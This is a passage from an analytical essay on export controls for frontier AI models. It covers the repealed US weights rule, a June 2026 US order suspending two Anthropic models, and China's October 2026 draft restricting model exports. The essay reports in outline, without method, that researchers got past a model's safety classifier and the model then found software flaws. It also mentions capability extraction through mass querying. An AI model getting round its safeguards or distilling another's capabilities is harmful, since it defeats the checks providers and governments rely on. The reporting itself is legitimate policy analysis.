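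The nationality of the parent company therefore mattered more than the location, except in China and other countries under an American arms embargo, where the exception never applied. This favoured American cloud companies. A government in the Gulf or eastern Europe could have had a frontier model running on its soil, but usually only in a data centre controlled by a company from the United States or an allied country.

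### Objections and replies

Training compute is an imperfect guide to what a model can do, and it gets worse with time. At the eight-month halving rate that Woodward and Rogoyski cite, matching a model that took 10^26 operations in January 2025 would take about 1.25 × 10^25 by January 2027. The count also depends on a model's design. Because Kimi K3 uses only a small part of its weights for each token, the 6ND formula would let a developer train a model of that design on some 160 trillion tokens before reaching the threshold. As Ord argues, developers can also improve results by using more compute each time a model runs, which the count leaves out.

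BIS was targeting only the frontier and expected older levels of ability to be available abroad anyway, so it mattered little if models at those levels fell below the compute threshold. That reasoning holds as long as the most capable models are also the ones trained with the most compute, but it fails for a model that reaches the frontier with less. Tests of dangerous abilities would suit the purpose better, but a developer can run them only once the model exists, and someone has to choose the tasks and decide what counts as a pass. Compute was a reasonable way to choose which models to examine more closely, but a weak basis for a presumption that a licence would be refused.

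Other critics attacked the ranking of countries. The allied group excluded 17 of the 27 EU members, including Poland and Portugal, as well as Singapore, Israel and India. When the Trump administration turned against the rule, BIS said the rule had damaged relations with dozens of countries by giving them "second-tier status", according to Kharon, a company that researches sanctions and trade risk. The rule allowed a government to earn a larger chip allowance by giving security assurances, but it offered foreign companies no such path for weights.

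Companies also objected to the burden. BIS estimated that the whole rule, chips included, would produce 800 more submissions, or some 400 hours of paperwork at about half an hour each. That estimate left out the cost of upgrading data centres. The agency issued the rule without first consulting the public, which the 2018 Act permits, and gave companies 120 days to study it and comment before they had to comply. BIS (2025) recorded 67 public comments. Kharon names Nvidia as the most prominent opponent, and the agency later adopted the industry's complaint that the rule "would have stifled American innovation".

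Nvidia sells chips, and the rule limited chip sales to most of the world. Outside the allied group, the standard allowance for a country through 2027 came to roughly 50,000 H100 chips, excluding those for approved data-centre companies. The weights control affected only the few developers able to train closed models above the threshold, and they could still have served customers everywhere. The opposition that brought down the rule is therefore weak evidence that licensing weights was itself unworkable.

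### Abandoned in 2025, repealed in 2026

On 13 May 2025, two days before companies had to comply, the Commerce Department announced that it would rescind the rule. Kirkland & Ellis' client note *BIS Rescission of the Biden Administration’s AI Diffusion Framework* (2025) reports that the head of BIS, Jeffrey Kessler, told enforcement staff not to apply the rule, and that the agency planned a formal notice and a replacement. Gibson Dunn's *BIS Initiates Rescission of AI Diffusion Framework* (2025) reports that the replacement was to be "stronger but simpler" and to cover AI models as well as chips. Reed Smith's *BIS plans to rescind Biden era AI Diffusion Rule* (2025) explains that, in the meantime, BIS relied on its general end-use controls and warned exporters that these could apply to chips for training AI models.

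The formal notice took eighteen months. Until then, 4E091 stayed on the control list, because an instruction not to enforce a regulation does not repeal it. A company sending controlled weights abroad had to rely on the agency's assurance that it would not enforce the control. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access and Advanced IC Design* (2026) describes uncertainty throughout this period about which parts of the rule still applied.

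The repeal was part of a new interim chip rule (Gayed 2026, *Commerce Repealed the AI Diffusion Rule (91 FR 74970)*), which took effect on 19 November 2026 and is open for comment until 19 January 2027. The rule deletes 4E091 and most of the rest of the January 2025 text, but keeps the worldwide reach of the controls on foreign-made advanced chips and an exception for chip manufacturing. The foreign direct product rule for weights applied only to items under 4E091, so it no longer covers anything.

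No new control on weights replaced the old one. BIS (2026) said the November rule was meant to close a gap in the chip controls that let Chinese companies rent computing power abroad that they could not import. Exporters now need a licence to supply advanced chips if they know that a data centre will use them to provide significant computing power to companies based in China or another arms-embargoed country. Morrison Foerster puts the threshold at 12 million units of processing performance, or about 760 H100 chips. The rule could make it harder for a Chinese developer to train new weights abroad, but it does not restrict transfers of existing weights. It also requires licences for chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, with an exemption for American-owned companies. A shorter version of the ranking of countries therefore still applies to chips.

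Since November, unpublished American weights have presumably fallen under EAR99, the catch-all export class. A developer can send them to most countries without a licence, though not to a sanctioned buyer or for a prohibited military use. The Commerce Department can also require a licence by writing to an individual company, as it did to Anthropic in June 2026.

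## Access as an export: the US order of June 2026

Under the January 2025 rule, an American developer could have answered prompts from anywhere in the world without a licence. The Commerce Department reversed that position for one company on 12 June 2026, when it told Anthropic to get a licence before any foreign national used its two newest models. The order is the clearest case so far of the controlled-service form of asset status. The government lifted it after 18 days, before any court had ruled on whether a prompt and a reply can be an export.

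### From release to recall and back

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on 9 June. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that they are the same underlying model with different safeguards. Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public. Its classifiers, smaller AI systems that monitor each exchange, blocked requests that looked like hacking and, by design, many harmless ones too. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards, and Anthropic gave it only to trusted organisations in Project Glasswing, its defensive cybersecurity programme.

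Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick's letter reached Anthropic at 5:21 p.m. Washington time that Friday. Bloomberg obtained it, and News Times' *Lutnick's Letter to Anthropic Warned of Curbs on Top AI Models* (2026) reprints the operative sentence, which required Anthropic to apply for "an individually-validated license" before exporting the models to any country or any "foreign person". In export law, that term covers foreign companies and people who are neither citizens nor lawful permanent residents of the United States. The order therefore applied to a bank in London, a Brazilian student in Boston and Anthropic's engineers on work visas.

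Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality in real time. The same day, it announced in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that it would have to disable both models for every customer, including Americans. Both were off worldwide by midnight.

After daily talks, Lutnick wrote again on 26 June. Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* quotes his finding that "appropriate safeguards are in place" for certain trusted partners to use Mythos 5. The law firm Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) adds that the exemption also covered the partners' foreign employees and Anthropic's own. The approved partners were American organisations that run or defend critical infrastructure. The second letter did not mention Fable 5.

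Mythos 5, the more dangerous model, came back first. It had a short list of known users, while Fable 5 was open to a large public whose nationality nobody had checked. A government that controls a service through its users can more easily release a model with restricted access, however powerful that model is.

On 30 June Lutnick lifted the requirement for both models. Cybersecurity News' *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026) quotes the third letter, under which a licence was "no longer required", even for deemed exports. Fable 5 returned worldwide on 1 July, though Anthropic was still negotiating wider access to Mythos 5 for its other Glasswing partners. No American law required a model to have the government's approval, but Lutnick wrote on X that his officials had worked with the company to "analyze and approve" Fable 5, according to Enterprise AI World's *Anthropic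 Enables the Redeployment of Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*.

### Two accounts of the cause

Both sides agree that researchers at Amazon, a major investor in Anthropic that also supplies it with computing power, found a way past one of Fable 5's safeguards, and that the model then identified some software flaws. Just Security's *The Mythos Recall and Washington's Missing AI Safety Playbook* cites Wall Street Journal reporting that Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, took the matter to the White House. The two sides disagree about how serious the problem was and whether Anthropic had a fair chance to respond.

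*A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, by the law professor Rozenshtein (2026), reports the government's version as told by David Sacks, a former White House adviser on AI. In his account, officials asked Anthropic to fix the weakness or withdraw the model, and the company refused. Sacks said the bypass enabled the "operability of a cyber weapon" and called the order a reluctant last resort. A senior official complained to Fox Business of the company's "recklessness" and said the dealings had destroyed trust (*Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*). Lutnick gave a different reason in his letter. He warned that military intelligence services in China, Russia or other countries of concern could use the models, according to a Reuters report in Dawn, *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026).

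Anthropic replied that the flaws were minor and already known, and that other public models could find them. It had received only verbal evidence, and the letter contained no specifics. Fortune's *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down* (2026) cites a source familiar with the company who said Anthropic had 90 minutes to withdraw the model and no earlier notice of a national security threat. But Fortune describes several calls in which Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, told senior officials that the bypass was narrow. The company therefore knew about the complaint before the letter arrived, even if nobody had called it a national security threat. A person close to Anthropic told Reuters, in a report carried by the Miami Herald, that the government had tested Fable 5 before its release and approved it.

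Anthropic later published tests in which less capable models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, found the same vulnerabilities. In one case Fable 5 had also demonstrated how an attacker could exploit a flaw, and all eight other models that Anthropic tested could do the same, including a Chinese model, Moonshot's Kimi K2.7. If these results are right, the licence requirement did not deny Chinese intelligence any capability that this bypass unlocked. Anthropic ran the tests itself, but the officials quoted in the press described the danger without giving any test results. According to Anthropic, the Commerce Department's testing centre, CAISI, examined both the old and the new safeguards and agreed that they were extremely strong.

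The government still had a reason to worry that Friday. Fable 5 has the same abilities as Mythos 5, which Anthropic considered unsuitable for general release, but safeguards restrict them. A wider bypass would have given those abilities to any paying customer. Officials who hear of one gap cannot tell in an afternoon whether there are larger ones, and the company and the government took more than two weeks to review the evidence and test a fix. The fix, a new classifier, blocks the reported technique in over 99 percent of cases but also blocks harmless coding requests more often than before.

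### A letter with the force of a regulation

Lutnick used an "is informed" letter, in which BIS privately tells one company that particular transactions now need a licence. BIS usually changes its rules by publishing them, but the requirement in a letter binds at once, without public consultation. BIS has used such letters to stop sales of advanced chips to China, and the law firm HSF Kramer notes that Nvidia received one in 2025.

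Lutnick cited two provisions. Section 744.22 of the export regulations lets BIS require a licence when there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach a military intelligence service in a listed country, such as China, Russia or Venezuela. A clause of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security.

Neither provision fits the order well. Mayer Brown grants that the models' reported hacking abilities give the military intelligence finding a factual basis, but calls a licence requirement for every foreign person in every country unprecedented on these grounds. The risk of Russian intelligence using Fable 5 does not obviously justify barring a Canadian lawyer. The government could answer that Russian agents can pose as Canadians, since opening an account takes little more than an email address, but that is a reason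 to check customers' identities. Anthropic was not doing so, and has since changed its privacy policy to allow it to collect customers' citizenship.

The clause on emerging technologies requires Commerce to consult other agencies and give public notice before it names a technology as emerging. Four members of the House, two from each party, sent Lutnick twelve questions about the order (Rep. Liccardo's office, *Letter to Commerce Department on Frontier Model Export Controls*, 2026). They asked whether Commerce had taken these steps and, if not, what allowed it to skip them. They also asked who had tested the model, whether other models had faced the same test, and what Anthropic would have to do to get the order lifted. They requested answers by 26 June, the day Lutnick partly relented.

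### Whether a prompt and a reply are an export

Even a valid letter can only require a licence for something that counts as an export. When a customer in Paris sends a prompt to a server in Virginia, lawyers could treat the weights, the use of the running model, or the text of the reply as the export, and who needs a licence depends on which they choose.

| If the export is… | Customer in Paris | Foreign engineer at Anthropic in San Francisco |
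|---|---|---|
| The weights | No licence | Licence, if the engineer works with the file |
| Any use of the model | Licence for all use | Licence for all use |
| A reply containing controlled information | Licence for such replies only | Licence for such replies only |

Rozenshtein points out that the weights are the easiest to fit into export law because they are the technology itself. But a control on them would apply to foreign staff, including researchers the company might need to repair the safeguards, and not to ordinary users.

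The June order treated use of the model as an export. For people inside the United States, that holds only if use counts as a "release", because a deemed export requires a release of technology or source code. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* argues that a user's access is not a release. When BIS rewrote its definitions in 2016, it explained that briefly seeing an item is not necessarily a release, and that theoretical or potential access to technology is not a release because it does not reveal the technology. A Fable user sees the model's answers but not its weights, architecture or code.

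BIS has taken the same view of cloud services. In advisory opinions of 2009, 2011 and 2014, it held that using software over the internet is not an export if the provider hands over no technology or source code. The opinions were still on its website when the letter went out, and the cloud industry had planned around them. BIS can change its position, but a private letter to one company is a strange way to do it, because other cloud providers can't tell whether the old opinions still protect them.

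The government's best counterargument is distillation, in which one model is trained on another's outputs. If enough outputs can pass on a model's abilities, access over time might amount to a release of the technology. The danger is real, since Anthropic itself has complained that DeepSeek and other Chinese laboratories have extracted capabilities from its models by querying them systematically.

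The Harvard essay counters with a comparison to object code, the machine-readable form of a program. A skilled engineer can, with difficulty, recover something like the source code from it, yet the regulations expressly exclude object code from deemed exports. By the same reasoning, the chance of distillation should not make a chat session a release. This comparison works better for the student in Boston than for the customer in Paris, because the exclusion concerns releases inside the United States, and sending object code abroad is an export. For the customer in Paris, the stronger argument is that no copy of the program leaves the server. Distillation also takes very large numbers of queries. The risk of distillation could justify a licence for bulk use by competing laboratories, but the June order applied equally to someone asking for help with a spreadsheet.

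### When the reply itself is technology

Export law treats the information needed to make or use a controlled item as technology, whether a person or a machine wrote it. Just Security's *AI Model Outputs Demand the Attention of Export Control Agencies* concludes that a model's reply can therefore be a controlled export, just as an engineer's email can. Its evidence comes from the Law Reform Institute, which worked with a specialist in the separate rules for military technology. They asked models from four American developers plain questions, without trying to get around safeguards. Each model produced information that would probably count as controlled in at least one category of military equipment. Nobody tested the accuracy of the answers by building anything from them, so the test shows that the problem exists but not how large it is.

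The essay treats the company that runs the model as the exporter, because it decides who gets access and what the filters block. Civil liability for export violations is strict, so a company could be liable even when a user tricked the model. The exemption for published information would not always protect the company, because a model can combine scattered public facts into something nobody has published, and its reply goes to one person, not the public.

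A provider trying to comply would have to classify each answer as it appeared and know the nationality and location of the person reading it. Experts take hours to make one such classification, and users can lie about where they are. Blocking every subject the rules touch would severely limit the models' usefulness for ordinary engineering and research. The essay proposes stricter duties for the most sensitive subjects and an allowance for what foreign models can already do, which is more workable.

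This theory is the government's strongest basis for controlling dangerous replies, but it does little to justify the June order. Lutnick's letter required a licence for the models without naming any controlled item that their answers would help someone make. Under the theory, the obvious remedy is a better filter, which Anthropic already had a commercial reason to build. A ban on all foreign users would make sense only if the filter had failed badly, and the government and Anthropic never agreed that it had.

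Other legal powers would also have raised problems. The export control on model weights, 4E091, was not being enforced and never covered prompts. Emergency economic powers let the Treasury restrict some cloud services to Russia, but Congress exempted "informational materials" from those powers, and Fable's answers arguably qualify. Mayer Brown suggests using 0Y521, BIS's holding category for newly identified items. BIS could have published technical limits there for every developer. That would not have settled whether access is an export, but other companies would have known which models worried the government.

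### The lawsuit and the bill

Legion LegalTech, an American company that builds legal software on Fable 5 and has staff in Canada, sued on 23 June in the federal court in Washington. It asked the judge to strike down the order and claimed "immediate, irreparable, and existential" harm, according to The Next Web's *Legion LegalTech sues US over Anthropic Fable 5 and Mythos 5 shutdown* (2026). It mainly argued that Commerce had gone beyond the 2018 Act. Anthropic chose to negotiate rather than sue.

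Legion dropped the case after access returned. One of its lawyers, Diana Shutzer, said in Spencer Fane's *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360* (2026) that the dispute was about whether an agency can shut off commercial AI "without warning, without evidence, and without process". No judge ruled on that question or on the legal theory behind the order, so Commerce can use the theory again.

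Congress had begun to address the gap before the order. On 12 January 2026 the House passed the Remote Access Security Act by 369 votes to 22. CM Trade Law's *House Passes Remote Access Security Act* (2026) explains that the bill would let BIS license remote access as well as exports, re-exports and transfers. Its sponsors were thinking mainly of Chinese companies that rent advanced chips in foreign data centres, but the House text, as summarised in Freshfields' *Remote Access or Remote Possibility?* (2026), covers any foreign person who uses an item subject to American export law over a network from another location. If a model is such an item, the bill would cover the customer in Paris. The Senate version is narrower. IAPS's *Remote Access Security Act (RASA)* criticises its definition of cloud infrastructure as too restrictive, so that version may not cover hosted models. At the end of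 July the bill was waiting for a Senate vote, with the annual defence bill as a possible vehicle. An earlier version stalled in the Senate in 2024.

The bill is some evidence that BIS lacks this power, but not proof, as opponents of the June order claim. They argue that Congress would not need to grant a power the agency already had, but legislators often write down a power to end an argument, and the Senate sponsors claim only that the 2018 Act does not "explicitly" address remote access. The administration's own conduct is stronger evidence. In November 2026, five months after the Anthropic letter, BIS issued a general rule on rented computing power at the direction of the Treasury and the National Security Council. The rule requires a licence for supplying the chips, which is an export on any reading, and does not treat the customer's remote use as the export. It therefore does not depend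 on the letter's theory that remote access is an export.

### Voluntary review, with export controls in reserve

President Trump signed an executive order on advanced AI on 2 June, ten days before the letter. It invites developers to give the government access to certain models for up to 30 days before release, so officials can check them for dangerous cyber abilities. HSF Kramer stresses that the order expressly rules out mandatory licensing. Google, Microsoft and xAI had already agreed in May to let CAISI examine models early, according to the Washington Examiner's *Big Tech companies agree to share AI models with US government* (2026).

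After 12 June it was harder for developers to regard any of this as optional. OpenAI released its next generation of models, GPT-5.6, on 26 June to a small group of partners whose names it had shared with the government, at the government's request. It called this a "short-term step". Anthropic promised expanded early access to models and safeguards, staff to work alongside the government's testers, and a share of its computing power for joint research. By mid-October the administration had still not published its list of covered models or its review procedure.

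On 29 September AI companies signed another voluntary commitment with the president, the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The administration uses "super intelligence" to mean AI of every kind. The White House also set up an AI task force, the Super Intelligence Force. One of its vice chairs is Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer, who is responsible for the government's relationship with the laboratories and for how they report incidents.

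In October interviewers asked Michael whether export controls were an appropriate way to keep companies in line. He said they were and pointed to past limits on exporting encryption, according to Stan (2026), *Emil Michael says export controls can keep AI labs in line*. Michael recalled that Anthropic had refused to pull back a bypassed model and was under export controls within two hours.

The encryption comparison is weaker than it sounds, because the encryption rules covered products and code that companies sent abroad, while Anthropic sent only its models' answers. Michael also explained the controls differently from the letter. Lutnick cited the risk of diversion to foreign military intelligence, while Michael presented the controls as a response to a company that would not cooperate. Both motives may be real, but only the first is a lawful reason under section 744.22, and a future plaintiff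 would surely quote the second.

### Speed and due process

Amodei had asked for a power of this kind two days before he received the letter. In an essay of 10 June he called for mandatory testing by qualified outside experts in four areas: hacking, biological weapons, loss of control over AI systems, and automated research that could speed up the other three. Under his proposal, the government could block a model that an outside assessment found unacceptably risky. He also wanted protection against "political favoritism or arbitrary decisions". Yann LeCun, formerly Meta's head of AI research, blamed the order on Amodei's "fear mongering". That may explain the politics, but a licence requirement without published criteria is different from one based on testing and open to review.

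Rozenshtein argues that if Washington is going to switch models on and off as national security assets, Congress should write the standards and the procedure. One reason is consistency, since the government reportedly had no plans for similar controls on other models with comparable hacking abilities. Another is suspicion about the motive, since Anthropic was already in court over the Pentagon's decision to blacklist it as a supply-chain risk. In late August the judge in that case, Rita Lin, found the blacklisting unconstitutional and wrote that invoking national security "is not a blank check to punish and retaliate" (Axios, *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist*, 2026). Her ruling did not concern the export order, but it makes it harder to ask developers to trust unexplained decisions.

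The government's case rests on the need for speed. A working bypass can spread online within hours, while a normal rulemaking takes months. Publishing the reasons might also show attackers where to look. Michael promised that the administration would "act with urgency should there ever be a real issue", and the June order did take effect in an evening. It also led Anthropic to strengthen the safeguard, and access returned in under three weeks. Congress has let one remote access bill die and has not finished the next, so an administration that waits for a statute may have no power to act when a dangerous model appears.

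The need for speed is a good reason to let officials act before they explain themselves, but a poor reason to let them never explain. American federal judges can issue an emergency restraining order without hearing the other side, but it normally lapses after 14 days unless the judge extends it for good reason. Lutnick's letter applied "until further notice". A law on frontier models could instead allow an immediate suspension that expires unless the government shows evidence to a court or an independent panel.

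Such a law would also need a test of severity, and Anthropic has proposed one with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others. It scores a bypass on how much it adds to what an attacker can do with existing tools, how many kinds of attack it enables, how easily someone can turn it into a real attack, and how easy it is to find. The government would want its own version, because the companies being judged wrote the draft. By Anthropic's account, the June bypass would score low on the first measure because older models could do the same work. If the government's testers had found otherwise, they could have used a published scale to show it.

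## Weights as restricted technology in China: the draft of October 2026

China's proposed controls work the other way round from the June order. On 16 October 2026 the Ministry of Commerce (商务部, 2026) and the Ministry of Science and Technology published Announcement No. 48, a draft that would add 40 technologies, 23 of them in AI, to the country's list of controlled technology exports. A Chinese developer would need a licence to send the weights of its most capable closed models abroad, but foreigners could keep using those models over the internet without one. The draft is also public and would apply to every developer, whereas Lutnick wrote privately to a single company.

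### The catalogue and the dual-use lists

The list is the Catalogue of Technologies Prohibited or Restricted from Export. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, translated the July 2025 version as *Chinese Catalogue of Technologies Prohibited or Restricted from Export*. Nobody may export a technology in the prohibited part, and exporters need permission for anything in the much longer restricted part. The grounds for listing a technology include national security, public morality, health and the environment. In July 2025 the ministries removed traditional Chinese building techniques and added methods of making materials for lithium-ion batteries. CSET reads the addition as a sign of confidence that China leads the world in them.

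The State Council's regulations on technology trade require exporters to get permission in two steps. The exporter first applies to officials, who have 30 working days to decide. If they approve, they issue a letter of intent, which the exporter needs before starting substantive talks with the foreign buyer. After signing a contract, the exporter applies for the licence itself, which takes up to 15 more working days.

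China controls items with both civilian and military uses separately, under its Export Control Law of 2020. The ministry's *关于调整发布《中国禁止出口限制出口技术目录》的公告* (2025), the notice that accompanied the July 2025 changes, assigns dual-use technologies to that system. The 2020 law requires proof of who the end user is and covers transfers from a Chinese company to a foreign person even inside China. The catalogue is based on the Foreign Trade Law and covers technology that leaves China through trade, investment or technical cooperation. It has no equivalent of the American deemed export rule, so a French researcher in Moonshot's Beijing office could apparently work with restricted weights without a licence. It also has no equivalent of the American foreign direct product rule.

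AI has been in the catalogue since August 2020, when the ministries added recommendation algorithms and some AI interface technology. Washington was then pressing the Chinese company ByteDance to sell its video app TikTok, and the additions gave Beijing a say in any sale. Akin Gump's *The Ministry of Commerce published a draft amendment* (2022) describes the ministries' later proposal to limit the interface entry to systems for Chinese and minority languages.

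### What the draft would restrict

For large models, the draft covers weights, checkpoints (copies of the weights that developers save during training), source code and training know-how. Rong (2026), in *跑不了了，中国“AI禁令”震动全球*, an article from the magazine South Reviews, sets out the criteria. A model comes under the restriction if it meets any one of these tests:

- its training took at least 10^26 operations;
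- it has at least 2 trillion parameters, which is another word for weights;
- its abilities rank among the top ten in the world.

The compute figure is the one BIS used in January 2025. The parameter test is easier to apply, since anyone with the file can count the weights, but it is a crude measure of ability. DeepSeek's V4-Pro has 1.6 trillion weights and uses about 3 percent of them for each token. *8万亿，梁文锋也开始卷“超大* (2026), from the Chinese technology news site Huxiu, reports that DeepSeek is training a model of about 2 trillion weights and plans one of 8 trillion, and that Alibaba is aiming for 5 to 10 trillion. If those plans hold, the parameter test will soon cover most Chinese flagship models, whatever their rank.

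The ranking test fits the idea of a strategic asset best because, unlike a fixed threshold, it stops covering a model that falls out of the top ten. But officials have to choose a ranking, and leaderboards differ. A developer near tenth place could need a licence for its weights one month and not the next. The ministry has promised to remove outdated technologies from the list, which would matter most for models that stay restricted only because of their size.

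The draft also sets criteria based on training data, which apply to models of any size. China's Data Security Law of 2021 defines core data as data that bears on national security, the lifelines of the economy, important aspects of people's livelihood or major public interests. "Important data" is the next tier down. The draft would prohibit the export of models trained on core data to provide services, and restrict the export of those trained on important data. A small medical model could therefore need a licence if officials class the hospital records it was trained on as important data.

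The draft has separate entries for agents, AI systems that plan and carry out tasks with software tools. An agent framework is restricted if, for example, it can break a task into at least 20 steps, with 80 percent accuracy in the breakdown and 90 percent success on the steps. A framework can also be restricted if it coordinates 60 agents at once or chooses correctly among 200 outside tools, again with minimum success rates. Another entry covers systems that make fast decisions in changing environments and, among other criteria, beat 90 percent of humans on standard game tests. Rong notes that some Chinese video-game AI already does better than that, so officials could review a game's decision engine even though the game itself can be exported freely. The draft would ban exports of high-performing agents built mainly for defence, critical infrastructure or core government work.

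Two entries on hacking show how hard it is to divide a general-purpose model by function. The draft would ban exports of technology for generating and mutating malicious code with AI. It would only restrict technology for finding software flaws with AI, which could still be exported with a licence. As the dispute over Fable 5 showed, one set of weights can find a flaw and write the code to exploit it. If officials applied the entries to general models, they would have to choose between a licence and a ban for the same weights. Applying them only to specialised tools would leave out the models that are best at hacking.

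### The Manus sale and the duty to register

The draft also addresses a problem unrelated to weights. Manus, a Chinese start-up, became famous in the spring of 2025 for an agent that ran on other companies' models. That summer it moved its headquarters and core staff to Singapore, and in December Meta announced it would buy the company for $2 billion to $2.5 billion. Chinese authorities opened an investigation within two weeks. In April 2026 the foreign investment review office of China's state planning agency prohibited the purchase and told the parties to undo it. Manus announced in August that it had ended the arrangement and was independent again.

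Rong says the case pushed the new controls forward. The investment review worked, but only after the company had moved and found a buyer. A State Council regulation on outbound investment, in force since 1 July 2026, covers the movement of companies and shares, and the catalogue is meant to specify in advance which technologies are restricted. Rong calls these technologies "national core assets", a phrase close to "national strategic assets".

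One part of the new system is already in force. Since 16 October, anyone exporting a technology named in the draft has had to register first on the Ministry of Commerce's website, and this will continue until the revised catalogue takes effect. The duty applies when a company

- transfers ownership of the technology abroad;
- licenses technology from China for use abroad;
- passes to a foreign owner or controller, if it owns the technology;
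- receives a notice from the ministry telling it to register.

Exporters judge for themselves whether their technology is on the list. They report the parties, the destination, the technology and its purpose, and the expected price. Companies also had to register exports already under way on 16 October. The announcement sets no waiting period and no grounds for refusal, so registration is a form of notification. Under this rule, the ministry would still have learned about Manus earlier. If the move to Singapore put the technology under a foreign holding company, Manus would have had to register it months before Meta made its offer.

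Ting Peng, a trade lawyer at the firm BZW quoted in China Money Network's *China Proposes New Export Controls on AI Technology* (2026), notes that the duty goes beyond ordinary technology transfers and can affect cross-border investment, intellectual property deals and company sales. This makes it broader than any duty in the American rules on weights. BIS regulated transfers of the weights themselves, while a foreign purchase of an American laboratory would go to a separate investment review.

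### Service and deployment

Most Chinese AI companies sell access to foreigners, so they needed to know whether that would count as an export. The ministry's spokesperson answered on the day of the announcement, in a Q&A published as CCTV News' *商务部新闻发言人就修订《中国禁止出口限制出口技术目录》答记者问* (2026). The test is whether restricted technology moves from inside China to outside. A company that offers a restricted model through an API (a connection that lets other software send it prompts), an app, a website or a subscription is not exporting it. Installing the model on servers abroad is an export and needs a licence. If the servers belong to the Chinese company's own overseas cloud, the company can get an automatic licence, because the ministry considers the risk there easier to control.

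Under the Chinese draft, a customer in Paris could prompt a restricted model on a server in Hangzhou without permission, but a French bank that wanted the same closed model in its own data centre would have to wait while the developer applied for permission. This is close to the line BIS drew in January 2025 and nearly the reverse of the June order. Under both the draft and the 2025 rule, who holds the weights matters most once they have crossed the border. BIS favoured hosts headquartered in the United States or an allied country, and China would favour hosts that its own companies own and run.

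The draft controls have some gaps. The spokesperson's exemption for online services covers restricted models. It is unclear whether a company could also offer foreigners a model trained on core data, because the technology in that model is on the prohibited list. "Lightweight" versions that run on a customer's own device also fall outside the controls, although the customer then holds a set of weights. Training a model abroad may involve no export of weights from China. Huxiu's *中国AI大迁徙* (2026) describes four Chinese engineers who flew to Kuala Lumpur in March 2025 with 80 terabytes of data on hard drives in their suitcases, to use about 300 rented servers with Nvidia chips. Weights made that way are created in Malaysia, so the export would be the training code the engineers brought, if it was advanced enough.

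American policy is closing part of that gap. The US rule of November 2026 on rented computing power makes it harder for Chinese companies to do large training runs abroad, and Huxiu cites a report that Moonshot gave up a $150 million lease on chips in Indonesia. The rule interferes less with running a finished model. Its limit of about 760 H100 chips is enough for about two dozen installations the size of the one Hyperstack used to run Kimi K3, so a Chinese company could still use Beijing's automatic licence to serve a modest number of customers from its own servers in Jakarta.

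A government that restricts only who holds the weights accepts that foreign intelligence services can use the model and that foreign laboratories can distil it. China has less to lose from this than the United States. American laboratories have stronger models and little reason to copy Chinese ones, and Chinese providers can cut off abusive accounts. Beijing might see this differently if Chinese developers took the lead.

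### Kimi K3 under the two rules

Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion weights, well above the parameter threshold, and meeting one test is enough. It probably doesn't meet the compute test, which would take about 160 trillion training tokens, several times what developers of open models have disclosed for earlier ones. Its strong results against American models suggest that it also meets the test of ranking in the top ten.

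The draft exempts technology that has entered the public domain through open-source release or academic papers. Rong concludes that K3 and the open version of Alibaba's Qwen3.8-Max are therefore exempt. So is V4-Pro, which has fewer than 2 trillion parameters but is in the top ten. Baidu's ERNIE 5.0 has more than 2 trillion parameters and is closed, so it would need an export licence. The exemption covers only what the developer has published, so any unpublished checkpoints and training methods behind K3 would stay restricted.

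The January 2025 rule gives the same result for K3's published weights more directly, because it never covered open weights. The two systems would have treated K3 differently if Moonshot had kept it closed and the American rule had stayed in force.

| What Moonshot does | Chinese draft | January 2025 US rule |
|---|---|---|
| Leaves K3's published weights online | No licence | No licence |
| Answers prompts from abroad | Not an export | No licence |
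| Sends a closed K3 to an Indonesian firm | Licence | Licence only if training passed 10^26 operations |
| Puts a closed K3 on its own servers in Indonesia | Automatic licence possible | Licence only if training passed 10^26 operations |
| Sells K3's unpublished training methods abroad | Licence | Not covered by the weights entry |

The American column holds only if Moonshot trained on advanced chips subject to US controls, because the rule would not otherwise have applied. If K3 took fewer than 10^26 operations, BIS would have allowed the export of a closed version to any country, although K3 was among the strongest models in the world, while the Chinese parameter test would have covered it. A small model trained very intensively could exceed the compute threshold with far fewer than 2 trillion parameters, and the Chinese draft and the American rule would agree on that model.

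The last row of the table matters because the Chinese ministries want to keep the know-how as well as the weights, whereas BIS concentrated on weights. A buyer with the know-how can train the next model as well as run this one. In Ding and Dafoe's account of fighter engines, this kind of know-how is what rivals find hardest to copy.

### Open release

Publishing a restricted model after the catalogue takes effect would count as exporting it, but the developer would get an automatic licence, which the spokesperson described as issued more or less on filing. Companies would also get automatic licences if they build and run their own data centres abroad, have chips made abroad, do joint research with foreign resources or take part in setting international standards. Members of the World AI Cooperation Organization, which China proposed, would get further help with exports for training and shared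 technology.

Early practice is consistent with the promise. *China won't stop its AI from going global* (ChinaTechNews, 2026) reports that, by 22 October, DeepSeek and the Shanghai developer MiniMax had completed registration to release models openly and license them for overseas use. Yuyuan Tantian, a social media account affiliated with state television, made the announcement and had good reason to publicise two smooth cases. The announcement does not show how long a less favoured company would wait, or what officials would do with a model they thought dangerous.

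The proposal could have been much stricter. In July, Fortune (2026) relayed a Reuters report that officials had discussed limits on both closed and open models, possible national security charges for leaking the technology, and restrictions on who could fund Chinese AI start-ups. Gradient Flow's *What We Actually Know About China's AI Export Controls* describes options ranging from light registration of basic tools to keeping the most capable future models inside China. According to TechRepublic's *China Considers Export Controls on AI Models, Training Data and Chip Technology*, people in the industry warned regulators about the effects of tighter controls. The ministry says it consulted the main companies before publishing the draft, and the generous treatment of open release suggests that it took their views into account.

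Even with automatic licences, the draft would involve officials before the release of every restricted model, when an objection could still have an effect. Officials could later stop granting licences automatically without a new law. This gives developers abroad who build on Chinese models some reason to worry, though nothing in the draft blocks a release today.

### The ministry's reasons and other readings

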